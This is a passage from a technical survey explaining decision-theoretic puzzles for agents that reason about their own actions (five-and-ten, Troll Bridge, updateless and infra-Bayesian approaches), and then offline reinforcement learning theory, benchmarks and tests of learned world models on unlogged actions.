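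2. The agent finds it and takes the five, since 5 is more than 0.
3. It gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten, so the second half of P is true as well.

So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own program. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. P therefore has a proof, and if the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

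The proof contains no mistake, but anyone who took the ten would have had ten dollars. Unlike the agent with two buttons, which lacked information about the right one, this agent has all the information it needs, and thinking for longer only makes it more likely to find the proof.

An agent that searches the shortest proofs first and acts on the first comparison it can prove will take the ten, because the straightforward proof is short. Demski and Garrabrant then replace the universe with one that pays the same amounts but is harder to predict. This makes the straightforward proof longer but hardly changes the spurious one, so the agent takes the five again. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can repeat the spurious argument for the case where it does.

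### The cosmic ray and the troll

No real agent can be certain of its actions, because hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant respond with the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do badly in many other ways, so the agent expects a bad outcome if it goes right. If it goes left for that reason, its reasoning is flawed.

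Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent and 0 to a damaged one. One time in a million, a ray damages the agent and sends it right. If the agent also goes right deliberately one time in a billion, rays cause 99.9% of its right turns, and going right has an expected value of about 0.01. The agent therefore goes left, which keeps deliberate right turns rare. If it instead goes right deliberately one time in a hundred, the expected value is 9.999, and it goes right. The right path is the same in both cases, but the agent's habit determines what it expects there, and that expectation justifies the habit.

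A stricter device, the chicken rule, makes an agent take any action that it can prove it will not take. This blocks the spurious proof. The agent can prove that taking the ten pays ten dollars, so if it could also prove P (that taking the ten pays nothing), it could prove that it will not take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, and step 2 would fail.

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, argues against this repair. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. It follows a probabilistic form of the chicken rule, crossing if it gave crossing a probability of zero and otherwise taking the action with the higher expected payoff. If the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero, which a troll considers a dumb reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

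If the agent can prove that crossing yields a utility of −10 but crosses anyway, it must have crossed because it had given crossing a probability of zero, since staying yields more. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. The agent can therefore prove that if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing yields −10. The agent stays because it is certain that the bridge would have exploded.

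The agent would refuse to cross even if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001, when crossing is a good gamble unless an explosion is more than 99.99999% likely. Its refusal therefore doesn't come from weighing the risk. Experience doesn't prevent the refusal either. Demski describes a learning agent that crosses safely again and again, with a payoff of 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

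Readers of the essay disagree about whether the reasoning is mad. One defends it for an agent that acts only on proof. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, which would require proving that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski grants that this argument has some merit, but not for an agent that can take calculated risks. Another reader argues that someone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause.

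Demski compares the mistake to bad reasoning in chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. Distrusting queen sacrifices in general is sensible, but this player treats the move as evidence of being a poor player and then rejects it on that evidence.

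One such case is enough to refute a definition. If a formula for "what would happen if I crossed" predicts certain disaster for a bridge that would have held, it does not capture what people mean by the phrase. This refutation works only if people agree that the verdict is wrong, and not everyone agrees about Troll Bridge. Demski even allows that the problem may be so hard that every reasonable agent must fail it.

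Demski makes "no claim that this sort of case is common" for learning agents. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, crosses the bridge from the start if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. If the estimate is too low and the troll punishes exploration, the learner may never learn to cross, but that is the familiar dependence on the prior. Demski and Garrabrant study these puzzles to understand a gap in the theory of choice, rather than because they expect future machines to have trouble with knowing their own actions. The gap appears even when the only task is to pick the larger sum of money.

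### Acts as interventions

The most natural repair is to treat the agent's action as if someone had set it from outside, leaving everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged. AIXI does this when it gives an action to a program as input. The results are sensible in all three cases. Taking the ten-dollar bill yields ten dollars, the chance of a cosmic ray is still one in a million if the agent takes the right-hand path, and crossing the bridge does not make arithmetic inconsistent.

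It is hard to know what depends on the agent's act. Suppose the agent plays the cooperation game from the previous section against an exact copy of itself. If the intervention changes only the agent's own move, the agent always gains 1 by defecting, so both defect and get 1 each. If it changes both moves, cooperating is better, because each then gets 2. Leaving everything else as it was doesn't settle whether the copy's move changes, because that move may or may not be part of everything else. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. The agent cannot observe from inside where that boundary lies.

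Philosophers have a related worry about determinism. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* sets out two plausible claims: if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and the universe would have started out the same. But in a deterministic world the laws and the starting conditions fix the choice, so the claims appear to conflict, and many philosophers think that rejecting either one creates problems for causal decision theory. Gallow argues that causal models can respect both, though the commentary calls the argument unconvincing.

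Even when it is obvious where to make the cut, an intervention specifies only what the agent should hold fixed. AIXI, for example, treats every action as an intervention and can still be wrong forever about the right button.

### Acts as accidents

Another remedy is for the agent to explore, so that no act has probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory steps as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

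Their objection is that an accidental act may have different consequences from a chosen one. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The job is worth 100, and stealing adds 20. The interviewer cannot foresee a random theft, or may overlook a single lapse, so the exploring agent learns that stealing brings in 120. But if it adopts a policy of stealing, the interviewer sees this in the code and doesn't hire it, so it gets nothing. At the troll's bridge the agent makes the opposite error, because exploratory crossings end in explosions while deliberate ones would have been safe.

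The exploration theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the next percept depends only on the history and the action, so the agent's reasons for acting make no difference. A world that contains an interviewer with access to the agent's source code violates that assumption.

### Policies in place of acts

An agent can also choose a whole pattern of responses in advance. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever the agent's earlier self would have wanted to commit to. Demski and Garrabrant explain its appeal with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice always loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief.

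Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says the probability that it is high is zero, and she loses nothing in this game. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one, or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides the low card, even though hiding it costs her 25 cents in this game.

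Demski and Garrabrant object that updatelessness requires the earlier self to foresee every situation, while a limited agent keeps thinking of possibilities it had not considered before. A Solomonoff predictor's prior already covers every computable possibility, but the predictor faces a different difficulty. Alice's choice with a low card depends on what Bob would have said if the card had been high, which is a branch she does not observe. Later observations do not correct beliefs about such branches, so the updateless agent relies on the beliefs that learning improves least. Updatelessness also gains nothing in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent makes only one choice and a policy is the same thing as an act.

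Opinions differ on how much remains to be done. In a newsletter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) quoted Demski as regarding the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics, but also pointed to Alex Mennen's critique of a core argument for that view. Formal work has continued in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which sketches conditions under which agents that follow several versions of updateless decision theory keep their properties over time.

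### Sets of probabilities

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. This suits an agent that is smaller than its world, because a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, like the rules in Kusum's theorem that give only a range. A hypothesis also assigns a set to every policy, including those the agent does not adopt, so the agent never has to divide by the probability of its own act.

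In the cooperation game, the theory's set allows the copy to make either move, but the theory gives an unlimited reward to any outcome in which the two moves differ, so the worst case never includes such an outcome. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, and the agent cooperates without having to decide whether its choice causes the copy's.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same idea to lost probability. They know of no strong argument for interpreting it as a chance of death, and propose treating it as ignorance. If M gives 0.6 to a 0 and 0.2 to a 1, the missing 0.2 may belong to either, so the probability of a 0 is between 0.6 and 0.8. The value of a policy is then its expected reward when the missing probability is assigned in the least favourable way. If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0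 is possible, this equals AIXI's usual value.

Otherwise the two readings can recommend different actions. In one example, a machine pays 1 for one action and 2 for the other, but the second has an even chance of ending the run before it pays. The first reward has weight 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the run is read as death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, in the worst case the machine pays 1 at every step from then on, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3.

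The weakness of this approach is that it judges each action by its worst case. Suppose the left button pays 0.5, and the agent's only hypothesis about the right button allows both a payment of 0.9 and a permanent jam. The agent values the right button at 0 and never presses it, and pressing the left button does not rule out a jam. A Bayesian who thought a jam only 1% likely would expect about 0.89 from the right button and press it at once. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a better-founded way of normalising M might be preferable.

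The treatment of copies is also limited, because the agent has to learn whether the copy's move always matches its own, which is part of a hypothesis. If both players cooperate in every round, they never find out what the copy would have done if the agent had defected.

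## Offline reinforcement learning: theory and experiments on fixed data

Every agent in the earlier sections could have pressed the right button, even if its beliefs kept it from doing so. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't try anything until training is over. It receives a fixed log of what some other policy did and works out its own policy from that. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* why this is useful. Most reinforcement learning runs in a simulator, where a bad experiment does no harm. But nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient or a student, and bad experiments on real ones can harm them. Records of past treatments and lessons already exist, and an offline learner can train on those instead.

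The setting is simpler than AIXI's in that the learner sees the full state of the environment. Each entry in the log consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The policy that chose the logged actions is called the behaviour policy. From the log, the learner estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards if it takes action a in state s and follows its own policy afterwards. This sum is not scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, it is 10.

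### Guesses that get selected

Learners usually estimate these values by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate as the target for another:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the learner's current policy chooses the action π(s′). If the log has no example of that action in s′, the target contains a guess at its value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

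When the learner stores a separate value for each state and action, its guess about an unlogged action comes from the value it started with. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning, the standard algorithm that always bootstraps from the highest-valued action, converges on a fixed log to the optimal values for an altered environment. In that environment, every unlogged action ends the run and gives a reward equal to its starting value in the learner's table. The log never changes that value, just as left presses never change the odds between two hypotheses about the right button. A neural network's values for unlogged actions do change during training, because it generalises from the logged ones, but the log contains no data on those actions that could correct them.

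Choosing the highest value makes this much worse. Suppose a state offers ten equally good actions, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the learner picks the highest, and the highest of ten such errors is 1.54 on average. Bootstrapping passes this error back to the preceding state, where the learner again picks the highest of ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of updates changes an average error of b to 0.9(b + 1.54). Starting from zero, the error grows to 1.4, 2.6 and 3.8 in the first three rounds and settles at 0.9 × 1.54/0.1, or about 14. An action whose true value is 10 then has an estimated value of about 24.

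An agent that can act tries the actions it overrates and corrects its estimates, so the errors that last are mostly pessimistic. A learner with only a fixed log can't try those actions, so its optimistic errors last too, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overrated actions.

### The Hopper experiment

Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm in which one network estimates values and another outputs the action that the first rates highest. They trained it without any interaction on three kinds of log:

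- everything that another DDPG agent did in a million steps of training, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety;
- the growing log of a second DDPG agent that trained at the same time, so that both learned from identical data but only one chose the actions;
- a million steps by an agent that had already finished training and served as an expert.

In all three cases the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, yet the gap in performance was large in every trial. The acting agent kept collecting evidence about the actions it currently favoured, while the offline learner could not do this for its own favoured actions. The learner trained on the expert's log soon switched to actions the expert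 had never taken, because it overestimated their value.

The proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts which actions the learner can choose. One network learns to propose actions that resemble those in the log, another adjusts them slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, though plain copying did better than BCQ on the expert's log. When the demonstrator took random actions 30% of the time and added noise to the rest, BCQ did far better than the demonstrator, so it was doing more than copying.

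A theorem for small deterministic environments shows that a learner can evaluate a policy without error, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy uses only state–action pairs in the log. One trial of each pair is enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner's values for other pairs are accurate, and BCQ does well by never relying on them.

### Measuring coverage

Whether a log can support an evaluation depends on its coverage, and theorists usually measure this with a ratio. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends on a state–action pair, counting later steps less because of discounting, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's entries with that pair. The coverage coefficient is

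$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If 5% of the presses in a log of the two-button machine are on the right button, the policy of always pressing right has a coefficient of 20, and the policy of always pressing left has one of about 1.05. If the log contains no right presses, the coefficient for always pressing right is infinite.

Covering pairs is much easier than covering whole sequences. Suppose the log comes from an operator who pressed the two buttons at random, and the task is to evaluate twenty left presses in a row. Importance sampling, which reweights whole runs, can use only the runs in which the operator pressed left all twenty times, about one in a million. But if the machine has a single state, C is 2, and methods based on values can learn from every left press.

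Requiring a log to cover every policy well is still a strong assumption. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two choices at each of twenty steps, there are about a million paths, so for any log, some policy has a coefficient of at least a million. Most recent theory therefore assumes only that the log covers one good policy.

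### Pessimism

With a log like that, picking the option with the highest average payout fails. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with slot machines. One machine always pays 1/2, and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose a log of 1,000 pulls has 980 pulls of the first machine and one pull of each of twenty others. There is an over 99% chance that at least one of the twenty paid 1 on its only pull, and a learner that trusts the averages will then switch to such a machine and halve its average payout.

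Their alternative subtracts a penalty from each arm's average that shrinks as the number of pulls N(a) grows:

$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here A is the number of arms, and δ is the accepted risk of error. With 21 arms and δ at 0.001, the penalty is about 2.3 for a single pull and 0.07 for 980 pulls. The lucky arm scores −1.3 and the good arm 0.43, so the learner keeps the good one. Theorists call this principle pessimism. The score is a lower confidence bound, which the true average very probably exceeds.

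Jiang and Xie state a version for environments with many states. The learner starts with a class F of candidate value functions and a class Π of policies. For each policy it keeps the candidates that are consistent with the log, takes the lowest value any of them gives the policy, and then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. If J is a policy's true value and π̂ the chosen policy, then for any fixed policy π in the class

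$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \ln(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of log entries, V_max is the largest possible value, and the sign hides a constant. The theorem assumes that F contains the true value function of every policy in Π. For the comparison policy π it also requires Bellman completeness, meaning that a bootstrapping update applied to any function in F gives another function in F.

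The bound contains only C_π because of three facts. The chosen policy's true value is at least its lowest value, since its true value function passes the check against the log. Its lowest value is at least that of π, because the learner chose the policy whose lowest value was highest. And the lowest value of π is close to its true value if the log covers π. The lowest value of a poorly covered policy can be far below its true value but not above it, so the learner won't choose a policy because its value was overestimated.

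Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate the two sources of loss. Pessimism removes spurious correlation, such as the lucky arm, but no algorithm removes the intrinsic uncertainty that arises when the log doesn't cover what the best policy does. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their pessimistic algorithm is as good as possible, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of a run. It needs no coverage assumption, but its guarantee is weak when coverage is poor.

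Pessimism does not help the learner find a better button that is missing from the log. The learner avoids that button, as the worst-case agents of infra-Bayesianism do. This does not violate the theorem, because C_π is infinite for the better policy.

When the optimal arm makes up more than half of the log, choosing the most frequently pulled arm can work better than pessimism. Its expected loss shrinks exponentially with the size of the log, whereas choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound guarantees only a loss that shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that size. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty size is optimal both for such logs and for more mixed ones.

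### When good data are not enough

An example with two states and no choices shows why Bellman completeness matters. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. The learner has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w. Setting w = 0 gives the correct value, zero, for both states. The log contains both states equally often, so coverage is excellent.

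Both states lead to state 2, so both targets are 2γw. The best-fitting new number w′ minimises (w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)², so w′ = 1.2γw. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of fitting multiplies w by 1.08. After a hundred rounds, the error has grown about 2,200-fold. More data would not help, because the fit is already exact. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1996 that this method can diverge even in conditions this favourable.

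A better algorithm might avoid the divergence, so theorists looked for limits that apply to every algorithm. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's value function is a linear combination of d known features and that the log covers all the feature directions as evenly as possible. In a one-step problem, ordinary regression would then find the values from a modest amount of data. Over H steps, though, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, because the errors at each step are amplified at the step before it. With eight features and twenty steps, that is about a trillion samples.

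This lower bound depends on a weak notion of coverage, since a log can contain every feature direction and still lack the states and actions that the policy visits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore required the data to cover the state-action pairs themselves. In their first theorem, C is at most 16 for everything any policy can reach, there are two actions, and the learner is given two candidate functions that include the true value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, or about 10¹⁰ samples for 10³⁰ states.

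The obstacle is over-coverage, meaning that the log contains states no policy can reach. Entries from these states mix with the others, so the learner cannot tell which of several environments it is in. Real logs come from real policies, which visit only reachable states. A second theorem covers such logs, but it is weaker. The required number of samples is on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. With C at 64, the second quantity is only 4. The bound reaches a billion samples only if C is at least about 960, γ is at least 0.967 and S is huge. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but practitioners can learn little from it about a log with decent coverage.

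### Remedies and how they score

Practical methods mostly combine three ideas. The simplest is to stay near logged actions, as BCQ does. A common way is to train the policy to maximise

$$Q(s,\tilde a) - \alpha\,\lVert \tilde a - a\rVert^2$$

where ã is the policy's action, a is the logged one, and α sets how strongly the policy must imitate. Another idea is to lower the values of unlogged actions, for instance by training several value networks and using the lowest estimate. In the example with ten equally good actions, suppose the learner has four independent estimates of each action and takes the lowest of the four before choosing the best action. The expected error of the winner drops from 1.54 to almost exactly zero. Networks trained on the same log tend to err together, though, so the real gain is smaller.

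The third idea is to train the policy in a learned model of the environment and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. If the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for the right button and the uncertainty penalty is 0.5, the right button is valued at 0.4, so the policy chooses the left button, which is valued at 0.5.

For years it was hard to tell which of these methods worked best. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that earlier work had often tuned its methods by running candidate policies in the environment, without reporting how often. The offline setting forbids such runs, and they hide extrapolation error because researchers can discard policies that the runs show to depend on a bad guess. The paper proposed a protocol that counts these runs. Two new methods, TD3-AWR without a learned environment model and MoBRAC with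 one, clearly beat the established methods under this protocol.

The strongest recent scores come from a method that stays near logged actions. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) modernised an older algorithm of this type and compared it with recent methods on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks, from mazes to moving cubes, with fixed logs. ReBRAC-v2 averaged 74.8 over ten categories, against 52.3 for the next best method, and scored highest in eight of them. On D4RL, an older collection, it also had the highest averages among the compared methods for the ant mazes (90.2) and for controlling a robotic hand (33.6).

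| Method | Main idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | choose only among actions like the logged ones | matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task tried |
| TD3-AWR and MoBRAC | one without, one with a learned environment model | beat established methods when tuning runs count |
| ReBRAC-v2 | reward imitation of logged actions, use lowest of four value estimates | 74.8 on OGBench, next best 52.3 |

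ReBRAC-v2 combines several remedies, so its results don't clearly favour one over the others. It uses the lowest of four value estimates when it improves its policy, and at test time it samples 32 actions, adjusts them slightly and executes the one whose lowest estimate is highest. It drops a different kind of pessimism, a penalty in the bootstrapping target for actions far from the log, because that penalty had made little difference in the earlier version. The recipe came from a search of about 600 configurations on six of the tasks, so some of its margin may reflect careful engineering. The best remedy also depends on the data. In earlier comparisons that Rashidinejad and colleagues cite, staying close to the log worked better when the log came from near-experts, and learned environment models worked better when it came from random behaviour.

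High scores are also weak evidence of accurate beliefs. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), copying the logged behaviour with a sufficiently flexible network, without estimating any values, does about as well on D4RL as many popular offline methods. A network that only copies has no beliefs about untaken actions, so a method can score well on these logs without such beliefs.

### The case against pessimism

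Pessimism guards against the worst case, which some researchers think is the wrong case to prepare for. Aouali's (2026) thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, studies logged bandit data such as records of recommendations and clicks. He judges a learner by its average loss over environments drawn from a prior. By this measure the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest expected reward given the log, is at least as good as any other, including every pessimistic one.

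The proof is short. Given the log, the expected reward of any choice is its average over the posterior, and the greedy policy maximises that average in each situation. The same reasoning covers actions that look good by luck. Suppose the true values of ten actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the log gives one estimate of each, with errors of the same size. The highest estimate averages 2.18. A Bayesian who knows both standard deviations halves every estimate, and so expects an average of 1.09 from the action with the highest one, which matches its average true value. Maximisation bias comes from using the raw estimates, so the Bayesian doesn't need a penalty to correct it.

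This requires a prior that matches the way environments really arise. In the slot machine example, a Bayesian might consider every payout rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. An arm that paid 1 on its only pull then has an expected payout of 2/3, so the greedy Bayesian chooses it over the arm that pays 1/2. If payout rates really were spread evenly, that choice would gain 1/6 per pull on average. In Rashidinejad's example the arm pays 1/4, so the Bayesian loses 1/4 per pull, as the naive learner does. Aouali's method worked well in simulations with a mismatched prior, but he lists guarantees for that case as an open problem. Another chapter of his thesis develops pessimistic methods for learners that reweight the log instead of modelling rewards.

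*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Its pessimistic learner was competitive with three standard methods on logged bandit data. It did especially well when the log rarely contained the actions that good policies take and when the learner's model could not represent the true rewards. One would least trust a prior under these conditions, so the two sets of results are compatible.

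Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, which is that a policy sees new evidence as soon as someone deploys it. In one of their examples, a log of car journeys covers the main roads well and a shorter side street poorly. If the main road takes 30 minutes and the side street is equally likely to take 10 (if clear) or 60 (if blocked), a driver who must commit in advance should take the main road, since the side street averages 35. But if it takes only 5 minutes to look down the side street and turn back, a driver who looks first needs 10 minutes half the time and 35 otherwise, an average of 22.5.

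They prove that the best policy under a posterior over environments generally has to adapt in this way, and that in some problems every policy that ignores its own history does far worse. In another example, an agent must find the one unlocked door out of four, and a fixed policy that guesses wrong will keep trying the same locked door, however cautious it is. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, reach a related conclusion for learners that continue to explore after studying a log, which may come from a somewhat different environment. Their analysis and simulations favour extracting as much information as possible from the log over being pessimistic about it. Neither result helps if trying an unfamiliar action leaves the agent in a state it cannot escape.

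### What a Bayesian mixture inherits

A Solomonoff-style learner could read the same logs. It would treat each entry's state and action as given, predict the reward and the next state, and reweight its hypotheses. If the entries are independent draws from μ, the bound on total error from the convergence proofs applies to the log as it does to an agent's own actions. A policy π spends at most C_π times as much of its time on any pair as the log does. So the mixture's average prediction error under π, over the n entries, satisfies

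$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf E\Big[\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_t(s,a)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{C_\pi \ln(1/w)}{n}$$

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For a 20-bit environment, a coefficient of 20 and 10,000 entries, this is 0.028 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality means a typical error in probability of at most about 0.12. If the log never contains an action that π takes, C_π is infinite and the bound is empty. The need for coverage therefore has nothing to do with neural networks.

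The divergence in the two-state example, by contrast, comes entirely from how the learner represents values. A mixture's hypotheses are whole environments, and the values computed from an environment are automatically consistent with its transitions. No update can lead outside the class, so there is no need to assume Bellman completeness. However, the values still have to be computed, which is impossible for M.

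Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to any algorithm, including the mixture, even though C is at most 16. The bound is consistent with the mixture's guarantee only if some environments in their construction have very small prior weights w. For a fixed discount factor, ln(1/w) must be at least on the order of S^(1/3) for these environments, so describing them takes at least on the order of S^(1/3) bits. The mixture still learns quickly from a well-covered log if the true environment is simple.

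AIXI is greedy in Aouali's sense, not pessimistic, and his result for logged data closely resembles the guarantee that AIXI is optimal on average over its prior. AIXI therefore has no maximisation bias when judged by its own prior, though it can still greatly overestimate an action's value in its actual environment.

Unlike an agent's own history, a log also records somebody else's choices. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to the right button giving a reward of 0.9 and to it jamming the machine. It studies a log of a hundred left presses by an operator, who earned 0.5 each time. A predictor that takes actions as inputs still assigns the two possibilities equal probability afterwards. A joint predictor also models why the operator pressed left. If it assigns 90% probability to the operator knowing the machine and choosing the better button, and 10% to the operator pressing left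 out of habit, then the log is ten times as likely if the right button jams the machine, and the probability that the button gives 0.9 falls from 50% to 9%. Methods that stay near logged actions rely more crudely on the same assumption that the operator chose well. That assumption is good when the log comes from an expert, but a joint predictor that is wrong about the operator will learn something false about a button nobody pressed.

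## Tests of learned world models on unfamiliar actions

Some offline learners first learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a state and an action, and then choose a policy by simulating actions in it. Researchers can easily inspect the model's beliefs about untaken actions by entering an action missing from the log and comparing the prediction with what really happens.

Researchers train world models on recordings that pair observations with actions. The model in *DriftWorld* (2026) receives the last few video frames and a list of proposed actions, and generates the frames that should follow. Training pushes the generated frames towards the recorded ones, so it corrects errors only about actions that someone took, but planning uses the model on many other actions. In *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a planner proposes 300 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the 30 whose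 predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, and proposes 300 more like them, for 30 rounds. This selection favours sequences that the model overrates, as happens with extrapolation error in value estimates.

The difficulty of a test depends on what is missing from the log. For a model trained on recorded car journeys, the log may include sharp turns in the city but none on a mountain road, so a sharp turn there is a familiar action in a new state. It may include trucks and icy roads but no truck on ice, which would be a new combination of familiar factors. Or the planner may propose braking harder than any driver in the log did, which is an action outside the logged range.

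### Models that ignore the action

A model can fit its log without learning what actions do. In Push-T, a standard simulated task, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target. The expert runs that make up the log nearly always start with the agent moving towards the block. Nam and colleagues point out that if a behaviour policy π chose the logged actions, the next states in the log follow the average

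$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$$

where T is the true transition probability. If the expert always takes the same action in state s, the sum has one term. A model that predicts "the agent gets closer to the block", whatever action it receives, then fits as well as one that has learned how actions move the agent.

Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut in LeWorldModel (LeWM), a recent model that learns from pixels. They held the state fixed, replaced the logged action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in regions where the experts' goal left them little choice of action. Low sensitivity can be correct, since some actions make little difference, but it appeared where the shortcut would be expected.

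Robot models have a related bias. According to *VLAW* (2026), world models fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations are too optimistic when they replay other action sequences. Also fine-tuning them on the robot's own attempts, including failures, removed most of this optimism.

### Familiar actions in new places

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tested a model called Dreamer 4 on the game Minecraft. The researchers gave the model no action labels for two of the game's regions, the Nether and the End, and then had it predict the results of actions there. On PSNR and SSIM, two measures of how closely generated images match real ones, it scored 76% and 80% as high as a model that had received all the labels.

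So the model applied much of what it had learned about the controls in places where it had never seen them used. But PSNR is logarithmic, which makes 76% sound better than it is. If the fully labelled model scored 20 decibels, the other would score 15.2, and its mean squared error would be about three times as large.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also reports success, with example videos of a robot model following entirely new action sequences. But these videos were selected, and a video can look right even when its physics is wrong.

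Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WMEval*, ran the same actions in the Unity game engine and in six interactive video models to check the models' physics. In one scene, an object should roll into another and topple it, setting off a cascade. Google's Project Genie moved things in almost the same direction as the engine, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 out of 1, but it produced the whole chain of events in only 3 of 15 runs. A model can therefore respond correctly to a command and still get its consequences wrong. The benchmark does not establish which actions were missing from a model's training data, so these failures cannot be attributed to unfamiliarity.

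### New combinations

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated scenes of falling and colliding objects. The videos contain no actions, but the opening frames play a similar role because they are the input that the experimenter varies. Each scene combined four of eight object types, and ten of the 70 possible combinations never appeared in training.

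Human judges rated 67% of the videos of new combinations physically abnormal when the training set had six combinations, chosen so that every pair of object types appeared together at least once. This fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60, while SSIM rose only from 0.943 to 0.951. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of combinations, but the number of training videos also grew tenfold, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

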